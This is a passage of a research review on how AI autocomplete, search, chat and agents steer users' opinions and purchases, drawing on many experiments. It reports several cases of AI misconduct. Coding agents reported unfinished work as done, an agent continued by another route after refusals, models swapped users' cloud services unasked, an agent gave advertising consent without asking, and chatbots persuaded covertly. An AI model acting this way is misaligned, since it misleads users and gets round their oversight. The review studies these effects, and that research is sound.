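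Even an average shift of 1 percentage point isn't negligible in politics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* cites research in which campaign advertisements moved vote choice by 0.7 points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. But the covert chatbot argued against whatever view each participant held. A company that favoured one side would need to persuade only that side's opponents, so the same influence on each opponent would move the whole population by less than 1 point.

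## Experiments that compare one interface with another

The effects reported so far are a poor basis for ranking the interfaces, because the experiments differed in much more than the interface. Autocomplete that favored one side moved people's views on social media by about 0.2 SD, one-sided search summaries moved attitudes by about 0.25 SD, and a single openly persuasive conversation moved views on an economic policy by 0.36 SD. Participants wrote for about six minutes in the autocomplete experiment and looked at a page for about 100 seconds in the search experiment. The summaries in the experiment by Xu and colleagues were entirely one-sided, while the autocomplete sometimes continued a writer's argument for the other side. The topics, questions and comparison groups also differed.

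Two experiments with the same tool show how much such differences can matter. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had some participants write a story about their own lives under a possible future policy, with inline suggestions from a model, while others read a story by an expert. The writers ended up more supportive of the policy than the readers, by 0.16 SD for science funding and 0.54 SD for satellite cybersecurity. The researchers had expected a larger effect for satellites, a less polarising subject, but that experiment also used seven attitude questions instead of two. Although the interface was the same, the two results differ by 0.38 SD, more than twice the difference between the autocomplete and the conversation above.

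The experiments also can't show that writing with a model persuades people more than reading does. In the science experiment, the writers imagined waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to training grants, while the readers read about a girl whose cancer was cured by immunotherapy. The writers' stories were also about themselves, so the content, its personal relevance and the interface all differed between the groups. Williams-Ceci and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving one group the autocomplete's arguments as a fixed list.

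### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison uses the same model, lean, topic and outcome, and assigns people to an interface at random. It also needs a neutral version of each interface. For chat and search, for example:

difference in steering = (leaning chat − neutral chat) − (leaning search − neutral search)

Without the neutral versions, researchers could mistake an effect of the interface for an effect of the model's lean. Allu and Kagan (2026) show in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* that an interface can change choices even when no version leans toward any option. They asked people in and around New York to pick an event from a catalogue of several thousand, and some participants had a chance to win tickets to the event they picked. One group searched with menus and a keyword box, another with a chatbot, and a third with both.

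People who had only the chatbot spent 26% more time searching and often took one of the first events it listed. People with both tools valued their chosen event about 22% more. Allu and Kagan give two reasons. Without a menu, chat users had to guess what the catalogue contained, so they searched too narrowly or asked for things that weren't there. Composing requests also took effort that they might have spent examining the results. The chatbot did no harm when people were looking for a particular artist, venue or team. Newer models did no better than an old one.

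Chat can also affect how people treat opposing views. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) compared web search with neutral conversational search. Neither detectably changed people's attitudes. But when participants then read one article that matched their view and one that opposed it, the conversational searchers favoured the matching article by more than twice as much as the web searchers did. The conversational searchers had also asked more questions that assumed their view was right.

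These habits could strengthen or weaken steering. A user who takes the first option in a chat is easier to steer towards whatever the model lists first. But if the school board member asks only why standardised tests are harmful, the question already assumes that they are, which could weaken steering by a model that favours testing.

### The same bookshop with search and chat

The experiment by Salvi and colleagues comes closest to a fair comparison of search and chat. The 20% baseline for sponsored choices applies to both interfaces, so a separate neutral version of each is less necessary.

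Participants chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, with an average price of $7.40, and expected to receive it. The search page showed ten books at a time with two sponsored ones at the top, while the chatbot showed five with the sponsored one first. Each chat user talked to one of five models, and the choice of model made no significant difference.

Participants who noticed no bias count as zero in the table's detection score. After the task, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. The researchers then revealed the experiment's purpose and which books were sponsored, and let participants choose again between the book and the money.

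| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Chat told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
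| Chat told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

Moving from search to chat changed sponsored choices by only 4.4 points by itself. This difference was not significant, though with about 400 people in each group, the true difference could be as large as 10 points. Telling the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the model's persuasiveness matters much more than the conversational format.

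The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. It shows that a chatbot steers people little if it describes every book neutrally, but no group saw persuasive descriptions on a search page. The extra 34.4 points could therefore come from the persuasive descriptions, the conversation, or the two together.

The chatbot's tactics suggest that the interface does contribute to steering. The chatbot praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation, but the best predictors of a sponsored choice were its caveats about the other books and its flat descriptions of them. These are correlations, since the model chose its own tactics. Still, a chatbot can easily make the alternatives less appealing because it describes all of them, whereas on many shopping sites each seller describes its own product. A summary of 200 comments is like the chatbot, since one author describes both sides.

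Telling the chatbot to hide its intent mostly made it persuade less. The detection score and the excess of sponsored choices over the 20% baseline both fell by roughly half, so the chatbot was no harder to notice for a given amount of influence. Its descriptions of sponsored books went from 67 words longer than those of other books to 29 words longer, and it tailored its pitch to the reader about half as often. Differences in tactics and language statistically accounted for more than 90% of the drop in sponsored choices.

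Salvi and colleagues tested concealment and labels in a second study a few weeks after the first, so the two groups of participants may have differed somewhat. Such differences are unlikely to explain a drop as large as 20 points.

Between 30% and 39% of participants initially kept their book, with no significant differences between the conditions. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the chatbot had created genuine conviction. The result could also be explained by many participants not caring much which book they got, since most preferred one dollar to a book that typically cost several. People may be easier to steer when they care little about a choice than when it matters to them, as the choice of a test does to the board.

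After the debriefing, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion conditions. If about 35% had kept it before, the drop is equal to roughly one in seven of those people. The share also fell among people whose chatbot had only put sponsored books first, even though the ordering had barely affected their choices. It hardly changed among search users. People may expect paid placement in a search engine but feel let down when they find it in a chat.

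### Conversations and single messages

In political experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and another study published the same year reached opposite conclusions about how much of a chatbot's influence depends on conversation.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, British adults either discussed a policy with a model or read a 200-word message that the model had written. With GPT-4.5, the message moved their views by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale, and the conversation moved them by 10.5 points, or 52% more. With GPT-4o, the conversation moved them 41% more than the message did.

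In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear advantage for conversations over a single general message. They ran two experiments with 3,681 Americans in total, one on immigration and one on political topics in schools. GPT-4 argued against each participant's view in one of four ways: a general message, a message tailored to the person, a six-turn conversation, or a six-turn "motivational interview". In the interview, it asked questions that might lead people to persuade themselves, and the researchers told it not to introduce new arguments. Most of these approaches moved people by 2.5 to 4 points.

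The two results conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues calculate that their experiments could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points. If a message moves people by 2.5 to 4 points, a conversation that is 41% to 52% more persuasive would move them only 1 to 2 points further. The experiments could easily have missed an advantage of that size, although their results make a 3-point advantage unlikely.

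The topics probably help explain why all their effects were so small. Immigration is among the most familiar and divisive issues in American politics, while the British study covered 707 political positions, on many of which people probably had weaker views. The American exchanges were also shorter, lasting a few minutes at most, compared with nine minutes on average in Britain, where participants could continue for up to ten turns. Arguing against people's own views can't be the reason, because in the British study people who initially disagreed with the model moved further than average.

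The studies also differed in what they held fixed. Argyle and colleagues wanted to know whether interaction persuades people by making them think harder, so they tried to keep the arguments the same. To check, they had a model condense each message or conversation to one sentence, and the sentences were similar across the four approaches. This shows that the main arguments matched, but not that each version contained the same number of supporting facts. The British study let the model add new material during the conversation, so it measured the whole difference between chatting and reading, including any extra information.

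Extra information probably explains part of the advantage. Across the prompts in the British study, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The motivational interview, a conversation without new arguments, was often the least effective approach in the American study. But the average British conversation contained only 5.6 claims, which would account for about 1.7 points at that rate. Unless GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 made many more claims than average, something else about the conversations must have helped, such as the chance to answer a person's particular objection.

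Researchers can isolate the effect of talking by presenting the same information in a message and in a conversation. But users who ask follow-up questions usually get more information, so this design removes part of what they would experience. Researchers should include that extra information when estimating how much a chat product steers people, but separate out its effect when explaining why.

The bookshop experiment didn't test a search page with persuasive descriptions, but the British results allow a rough estimate of its effect. In Britain, a message from GPT-4.5 had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation with it. If the same were true of books, persuasive descriptions on a search page would lead about 47% of people to choose a sponsored book, far more than the 22.4% who did so when the page only put sponsored books first. Buying a book differs from judging a policy, so only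 an experiment could confirm this estimate, though one would be simple to run.

### How much the writer supplies

Writing tools differ in how much the user contributes before the model generates text. A user may draft a whole text for the model to improve, or type a few words and receive a finished page. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* reports an experiment that varied how much users contributed while keeping the writers and topics the same.

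In the main experiment, 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals in three forms: a rating from 0 to 100, a list of reasons and a full paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then received one of the three and wrote a paragraph, which the participant could edit. About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing how they had been written and described the participant's opinion, personality and background. The researchers compared readers' impressions of the AI-assisted paragraphs with those of the paragraphs the same participants had written alone.

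| What the model received | Average change in readers' impressions (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Only the rating | 10.5 |
| The list of reasons | 10.2 |
| The full paragraph, with a request to improve it | 6.0 |
| The full paragraph, with a request to rewrite it | 4.8 |

Listing reasons hardly reduced the change, while supplying a full paragraph cut it by about half. The averages cover 20 qualities, including how clear and informative the text was, so they don't show how well each kind of input preserved the writer's opinion. Turning a list into good prose makes the text clearer, whether or not the model changes the argument.

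Over all the inputs, however, AI assistance made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. This effect is different from a lean towards one side. If a model makes supporters of testing sound more supportive and opponents sound more opposed, the average opinion in their letters may stay the same while the two groups appear further apart. The board would then get a false impression of the parents even though the model favoured neither side.

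Writers rarely prevented these changes. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. They had all just written their own paragraph, so they could easily have noticed a difference. Someone who gives a tool only a position and asks for a letter has no text of their own to compare it with, and may accept even more changes.

The researchers then tried to stop the model from exaggerating opinions. Instructing it to preserve the writer's position didn't help. Using a model trained on readers' ratings to choose among several drafts did reduce unwanted changes, but writers accepted the resulting texts less often. A tool that represents its users more accurately may therefore be less popular with them. In a further experiment, readers found AI-assisted texts more persuasive when the AI had changed readers' impressions more. The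 tool could therefore affect readers' views without changing the writer's own.

### Advice and delegation

A user can also leave the decision to the model. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with help from the same model in three forms. As an advisor, the model proposed a move that the player could change. As a coach, it commented on the player's plan. As a delegate, it made the move, and the player could not veto it. Players could refuse the model's help on any turn.

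Only the delegate seemed to raise a group's total gains, from about 54% of the maximum possible without AI to 62%, but this result was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The 54% figure also came from an earlier experiment. Despite the delegate's apparent advantage, 44% of players said they would choose the advisor for another game, and only 19% said they would choose the delegate.

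Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to a "human filter", meaning that players changed or ignored good advice but could not interfere with the delegate. But in their data, the trades that players agreed after using the advisor were about as valuable and numerous as those the delegate arranged. The main difference was that the offers players made without help were better in games with a delegate, possibly because the delegate's offers influenced the rest of the game. The model also took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn, which left players less time to think about its advice.

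The experiment measured how much players earned, and the model had no hidden preference. Overruling the model costs players money when its advice is good, but the same habit would protect them if the model were steering them towards an outcome it favoured. A fair test of agentic steering could use the same design with a model that secretly favours one outcome, and measure how much that preference affects the result when the model advises and when it acts.

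### Warnings, and the comparisons still missing

Warnings have had mixed results, and the interface alone doesn't explain why. General warnings did not reduce the influence of autocomplete that favoured one view, and disclaimers in the study of writers' inputs did not make people edit more or choose the AI text less often. Gao and colleagues got writers to accept less suggested text by showing them the AI's supposed values, but did not measure the writers' own views. In chat, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that an AI label made no difference, while a card quoting the chatbot's instructions halved the chatbot's effect. More detailed alerts also worked better on the biased search pages tested by Epstein, Robertson and colleagues. But the bookshop labels barely reduced sponsored choices, even though they marked each sponsored product. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the label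 without realising that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion. In support of this, people who had seen the labels lost interest in their books after the debriefing as often as people who hadn't. A warning may therefore need to explain how the model will try to influence the user, as the card quoting the chatbot's instructions did. A proper test would put the same warning into several interfaces, which none of these experiments did.

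No published experiment appears to have compared completion, chat, a summary and an agent that all have the same slant on the same issue. Several smaller comparisons are also missing. Researchers could compare a one-sided summary with a chatbot that makes the same points, or measure whether inline completion changes writers' own views more than rewriting does. They could also compare an agent that recommends a product with one that buys it. Measuring the effects again some weeks later would show whether some interfaces have a longer-lasting influence than others.

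The full comparison would need many participants because it estimates a difference between differences. Researchers would need about 3,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that one interface steers people by 0.1 SD more than another. Testing four interfaces, each with a leaning and a neutral version, would take about 25,000 people, or fewer if the researchers adjusted for participants' earlier views. That is a third as many people as took part in the British experiments on conversations and messages.

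## Studies of agents that choose and act for the user

If the school board member asks a chatbot which test to buy, she still has to place the order herself. An agent can place it for her. The agent's choice then stands unless she objects, so the default effect favors that choice, and she may never see the alternatives.

An agent that acts for a user can steer the outcome without changing the user's opinions. Suppose an agent that leans towards one publisher orders that publisher's test for 60% of school districts, while a neutral agent would do so for 30%. The steering is 30 percentage points, even if board members' opinions of every publisher stay the same. Most of the experiments on completion, search and political chat asked people for their views, and that method would not detect this effect.

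*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks to an agent, but only about one in ten would let it complete a purchase. An agent that leaves the purchase to the user can still steer them, because it has already chosen the items in the basket.

### From the request to the report

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages at which an agent has discretion: interpreting the request, deciding how to carry it out, and deciding what to tell the user afterwards.

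Suppose the board member writes, "Find a good reading test for our ten-year-olds and order it." The agent has to guess what "good" means or ask her. If it asks about her budget but not about disabled pupils, cheap tests gain an advantage before the search begins. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this kind of steering in shopping agents, though only with simulated users.

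The agent picks the search terms, the sites and the number of pages to open, then cuts the results to a shortlist and chooses one test. If it asks for approval, "Order this test for $4,000?" gives the user less information than three tests with their prices side by side. Its final report may leave out facts that would have made her reconsider. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 41% said that their coding agents often reported work as finished when parts of it were missing or broken.

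Small biases can add up over these steps. In an invented example, an agent chooses between two equally good tests but favours one. The favoured test has a 90% chance of passing the search and a 90% chance of passing the shortlisting, while the other has an 80% chance at each step. If both reach the end, the agent picks the favoured one 55% of the time. The favoured test's advantage is never more than ten points at any step, but if the steps are independent, the agent orders it 58% of the time and the other only 35% of the time. Someone who checked only how the agent chooses between two finalists would see a 55 to 45 split and underestimate the overall bias.

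Users may have trouble noticing such problems. Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users of agents descriptions of possible failures, such as an agent exceeding its authority or misreporting what it did. The failures that participants considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. The study recorded only participants' impressions and did not test whether people would actually notice the failures.

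### Shopping agents in a simulated shop

The most detailed evidence on the choosing step comes from ACES, a simulated online shop for testing shopping agents. An agent looks at a page of competing products and buys one. Researchers randomized the products' positions and labels to measure how much each position or label affected sales. The main results cover more than 11,000 purchases by three models from 2025.

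A product's position on the page strongly affected how often the models bought it, and the effect differed by model. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the second or third column of the top row. Moving it to the top left corner increased purchases by only half as much. A seller whose product moved from the second row to the first could roughly double its price without Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 buying it less often. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise the price by only 17%.

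Position still mattered when the researchers gave the agents the same products as a plain text list, as a shop might send them directly to an agent. The layout of the page therefore does not explain the effect of position. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product on the list, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Telling the agents to ignore position barely helped.

Labels also had strong effects. The table shows how often each model would buy a labeled product that it would buy 10% of the time without the label.

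| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Customer rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models were slightly less likely to choose products that the shop labelled as advertising and much more likely to choose products that it endorsed. A shop would therefore steer agents towards a product more effectively by endorsing it than by openly advertising it. Sellers can also influence agents through product descriptions. When another model rewrote one product's description without inventing any features, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one mousepad gained almost 22 points.

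The agents also tended to buy a few products and ignore others entirely. A model update could drastically change which products they bought. Human shoppers differ in their tastes and habits, so their purchases are spread across more products. If most school districts used the same model, one publisher might gain a large share of the market and then lose it after an update that no district requested.

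The ACES experiments had no human shoppers for comparison. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with field data on people. The agents searched more extensively than people did, and a low rank did less to reduce their chance of inspecting a product. But they were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list, a pattern not found among people. After inspection, position affected the agents' choices mainly when the models were set to reason little before acting. So a person who configures an agent to reason less, perhaps to save money, may also give the shop's ranking more influence over what it chooses.

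### Nudges that work on agents

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether sales messages written for people also work on agents. Across more than 80,000 trials, 17 models chose between pairs of similar products in an online shop. In some trials, the researchers added a line under one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that the review site Wirecutter had named it a top pick. Thirty people also made 1,500 choices from the same pairs.

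The added lines raised the chance of choosing a product by 9.9 percentage points on average for people, and by 37 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 31 for GPT-4o and 13 for GPT-5. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured, but in their own results, nine of the 17 models responded less to these lines than people did, including OpenAI's o3, at 7.7 points.

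The largest effects came from pairs with identical prices and ratings, where the messages shifted GPT-5's choices by 53 points and GPT-4o's by 62. The study didn't test people on those pairs, and they might also have followed the messages more often when nothing else distinguished the products. Some of what the researchers count as susceptibility is reasonable. Most models strongly favoured higher ratings and lower prices, which many shoppers would want if they gave no other instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano's behaviour is harder to defend, because it almost always chose the product shown first.

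The models' choices depended heavily on what the researchers told them about the user. Claims of expert approval had almost no effect when the models were told that the user did not trust expert recommendations. When told that the user valued them highly, the models followed such recommendations nearly every time and largely ignored price and ratings. The board member could therefore protect herself against a particular tactic by telling the model she distrusts it, but a casual remark about trusting experts might give a publisher's marketing far more influence than she intended.

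In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models with more time to reason resist nudges better. Using six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they sent 3,600 agents through a simulated grocery store, where each chose one of two products in six categories. Sometimes one product was already selected, and sometimes one was labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category.

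*Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, found that more reasoning lowered the share of agents that kept the preselected product from 92% to 86%, but raised the share that followed the satisfaction label from 96% to 98%. The label is at least relevant information, so an agent that reasons more has some grounds to follow it. Most agents still kept the preselected option, even though preselection gives no information about the product.

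The follow-up tested "decision models", which pick from a list of options without writing any text. They are much faster and cheaper than language models, and a complete shopping trip took them about six seconds and cost around a tenth of a cent. They kept the preselected product in 97.5 to 99.9% of choices and followed the satisfaction label in 75 to 96%. Without a nudge, they chose the target product 47 to 49% of the time. Each product was the target in half of the runs, so this figure would be close to 50% even if the models had strong preferences. It therefore doesn't support Kaltenpoth and colleagues' interpretation that the models were choosing almost at random. If the models did have strong preferences, preselection overrode nearly all of them.

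In these results, the web page steers the agent and the agent steers the user. This can happen even if the model has no built-in preference for a product, because the page's designer can introduce one. The user may also never see the nudge. The board member might dismiss the words "best seller" as sales talk if she saw them on a publisher's site, but an agent that visits the site for her may tell her only that the test suits her district.

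### What supervisors miss

A natural safeguard is for the user to watch the agent and step in. Tang, Chen and colleagues (*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 2025) tested this on web pages with 16 types of dark pattern, such as preselected consent and hidden information. They first ran six agents, including OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, and recorded whether each one avoided the dark pattern and whether its written reasoning mentioned the manipulation. Then they compared people working alone, the best agent working alone, and people supervising that agent. The supervisors could watch it work, take over and hand control back.

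The agents often failed to recognise the manipulation. Even when their written reasons mentioned it, they tended to put finishing the task first. In one case, an agent based on GPT-4o had to subscribe to a content creator. A misleading checkbox led it to conclude that subscribing required consent to personalised advertising, and it gave that consent without asking the user.

People fell for the designs for different reasons, mainly habit and mental shortcuts. Supervised agents avoided more traps than agents alone, but some designs still worked. Supervision was mentally tiring, and supervisors' attention narrowed as they followed the agent, an effect Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. For instance, a board member who follows the agent's progress towards the order button could overlook a ticked box for automatic renewal elsewhere on the page. Supervision also offers little protection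 against a trick that works on both the agent and its supervisor.

The people in this study knew their job was to watch. Someone who delegates a purchase so they can do something else would probably watch less closely, as older research on automation bias suggests. On the other hand, the agents dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may recognise more of these designs.

### How closely users check requests

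Most agents ask permission for at least some actions, so users don't have to supervise them constantly. The best figures on how people respond come from programmers, who have used agents longer than most people. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading files with passwords or other sensitive data to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

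Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote were about as likely as others to often approve some actions without close review (61% versus 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to check the remaining requests for approval less. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70% versus 43%). This difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long developers had used agents.

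These figures are self-reported, and "often" may mean different things to different developers. They also don't show how many requests people refuse. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. People who approve freely may therefore still be watching for problems.

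Several studies suggest that frequent approval is weak evidence of trust. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people see so many requests that they stop reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that people may approve out of habit or under pressure to finish. Refusing doesn't always stop the agent. One person interviewed for that study had turned down several requests, and the agent carried on by another route.

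*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests for permission per session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but the file can contain any instructions. Because the study looked only at reports of damage, it can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

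Even a careful reader of such requests learns mostly whether an action is safe. If an agent asks to install a particular piece of software, the developer can judge whether it is likely to damage her computer, but the request doesn't show which alternatives the agent considered or why it rejected them. Similarly, if the board member's agent asks to order a test, she can check the price and delivery date and approve the order without learning whether a better test exists. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that people agree with an AI's decision more often when they see it before forming their own.

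### Default picks by coding agents

Coding agents make many choices their users never asked about. A developer who wants a website with a calendar may not care which library (a package of ready-made code) displays it. The agent has to pick one, and the project may depend on it for years.

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) summarises research in which models favoured particular programming languages, libraries and cloud providers. They tended to choose widely used libraries and overlook less popular ones that did the same job. In some cases, models replaced a cloud service in existing code with another one without being asked, which is closer to overriding a user's decision than to filling a gap in the user's instructions.

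*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined changes that agents proposed to real software projects. The agents mostly used libraries that are standard for each programming language, such as React for websites written in TypeScript. When they added new libraries, they mainly added tools for testing and development, so they rarely made the finished product depend on more outside code. The paper describes this as cautious. Each time an agent chooses a popular library, that library gains more users.

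Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, asked leading models to recommend products in 161 categories. All the models had the same first choice in 28 of them. Models tended to recommend their own maker's coding agent. Claude models favoured Claude Code and OpenAI's models favoured Codex, though some GPT models recommended Claude. The models were only recommending products, and an agent working in an existing project may choose differently.

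Models may agree on a library because it is the best one, and developers working alone might choose it just as often, so agreement among models is not in itself evidence of steering. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for an experiment with no results so far, takes this into account. Its researchers will tell coding agents to use an outside library without saying which one. They will count a preference as systematic if, for most decision points, one library accounts for more than half of the choices and is the favourite across two agents and two programming languages. They will not treat an even spread as the neutral result, because that would assume that all the libraries are equally suitable. To measure steering, they would also need to know what developers choose without an agent.

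A single model's biases can affect users of many different agents. According to the *2025 AI Agent Index*, nearly all the agents it lists are based on GPT, Claude or Gemini. A developer who switches to a competing agent may therefore get the same model and the same choice of software library.

### What users would have chosen

One experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), asked people how they felt about the deals their agents had made for real goods. Sixty-nine of the company's employees each received $100 and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded with each other without checking back with them. In the market whose deals the employees actually carried out, the agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

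Anthropic also ran three parallel markets. In two of them, it randomly assigned some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the rest Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus obtained $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, sizeable differences given the median price of $12. But participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one of these markets and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

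The employees did not notice the disadvantage, even though they saw the results of all four markets before ranking them and so had more information than an ordinary user would. The weaker model bargained less well but had no hidden preference, so the experiment shows how easily people overlook a worse outcome but does not test how far an agent with a hidden preference could steer them.

Few experiments measure how often people reverse an agent's choice, although the final effect depends heavily on reversals. The simulated-shop experiments end once the agent has put a product in the basket or confirmed the purchase, and in the chip-trading game of Zhu and colleagues, players could not veto the delegate's move. The leaning agent in the example orders one publisher's test for 60% of districts instead of 30%, which is a steering effect of 30 points. If a tenth of the districts that receive the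 test replace it with another publisher's, the effect shrinks to 27 points, and if half do, it shrinks to 15.

A low rate of reversal would still be ambiguous, since people may keep a product because they like it or because it is too much trouble to return. Researchers would also need to know what the same people would have chosen for themselves. Mittal and colleagues note that satisfaction is a poor substitute, citing research in which people often regretted that an agent had exceeded its authority even when they rated the result as successful. An agent also needs to know more than what a person likes. In Project Deal, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

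## Tests of the same model across tasks and access routes

Researchers can also test a model without users by giving it the same issue in different tasks and comparing the outputs. Such tests are inexpensive and can show whether a model that leans one way in a chat leans the same way when it edits a text or works as an agent. However, they don't measure the model's effect on people.

### Edits that change the writer's opinion

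In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including gun control, nuclear energy and school uniforms. The models either turned a one-sentence argument into a social media post or improved an existing post. The researchers told them to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Text classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by how closely it resembled human texts on either side. The shift in stance is the new text's score minus the original's.

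Models from all five families shifted opinions in a consistent direction on most topics. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, made Twitter posts more favourable to every topic except atheism. The topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the shift may be a general tendency to write positively. But when the researchers added an ideological viewpoint to the instructions, the shifts moved in line with it, and a conservative enough viewpoint turned the shift in favour of abortion into a shift against it.

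The researchers also had each model write its own statement on each topic. The opinion in the statement correlated only moderately with the shift the model introduced when editing (r = 0.41), so stated opinions account for about 17% of the variation in the shifts. The true relationship could be stronger, since classifier errors would weaken the measured correlation. On atheism, the models expressed a positive opinion when asked but tended to shift other people's posts against it. A school board member who asks a model about standardised tests and gets a balanced answer therefore can't assume that it will preserve her opinion when it improves her email.

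In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared how models and people revise texts, using 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised them after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from a general revision to correcting only the grammar. They represented each essay as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and in a common direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits.

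These distances reflect style as well as meaning, and the models changed the style considerably, removing 31 to 56% of the pronouns even in their minimal edits. The distances alone therefore don't show that the arguments changed, but some examples do. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the edits generally pushed the essays towards supporting self-driving cars, but they based this on reading examples and did not count how many conclusions changed.

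They also ran an experiment with 100 Americans, who wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Of the 55 who could use a chatbot, about half had it write much of their essay. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people without AI. The participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so people without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. The heavy users felt that their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who had written alone.

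### From one edit to a whole network

Most edits shift a post only a little. To estimate what happens when many people use the same model, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended a standard mathematical model of how opinions spread. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. In every round, people mix their original opinion with the opinions their friends appear to hold:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average perceived opinion of friends

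Here λ is stubbornness, the weight people give to their original opinion. The AI edits each message before the friends see it:

perceived opinion = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × ν

The neutral point ν is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged, and m is the weight that the writer's own opinion keeps.

Suppose that stubbornness is 0.2, m is 0.9, the neutral point is 0.7 and the average opinion starts at 0.5. A message that expresses an opinion of 0.5 then reads as 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52, a shift of 0.02. After one round, the average opinion is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.516. In the next round, people write messages that average 0.516, the AI raises them to 0.534, and the average opinion climbs to 0.528. The steps get smaller because everyone's original opinion keeps pulling them back, and the average settles at about 0.557. The total shift is 0.057, nearly three times the shift in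 a single message. The researchers derive a general formula:

final shift = shift per message × (1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ) × (1 − m))

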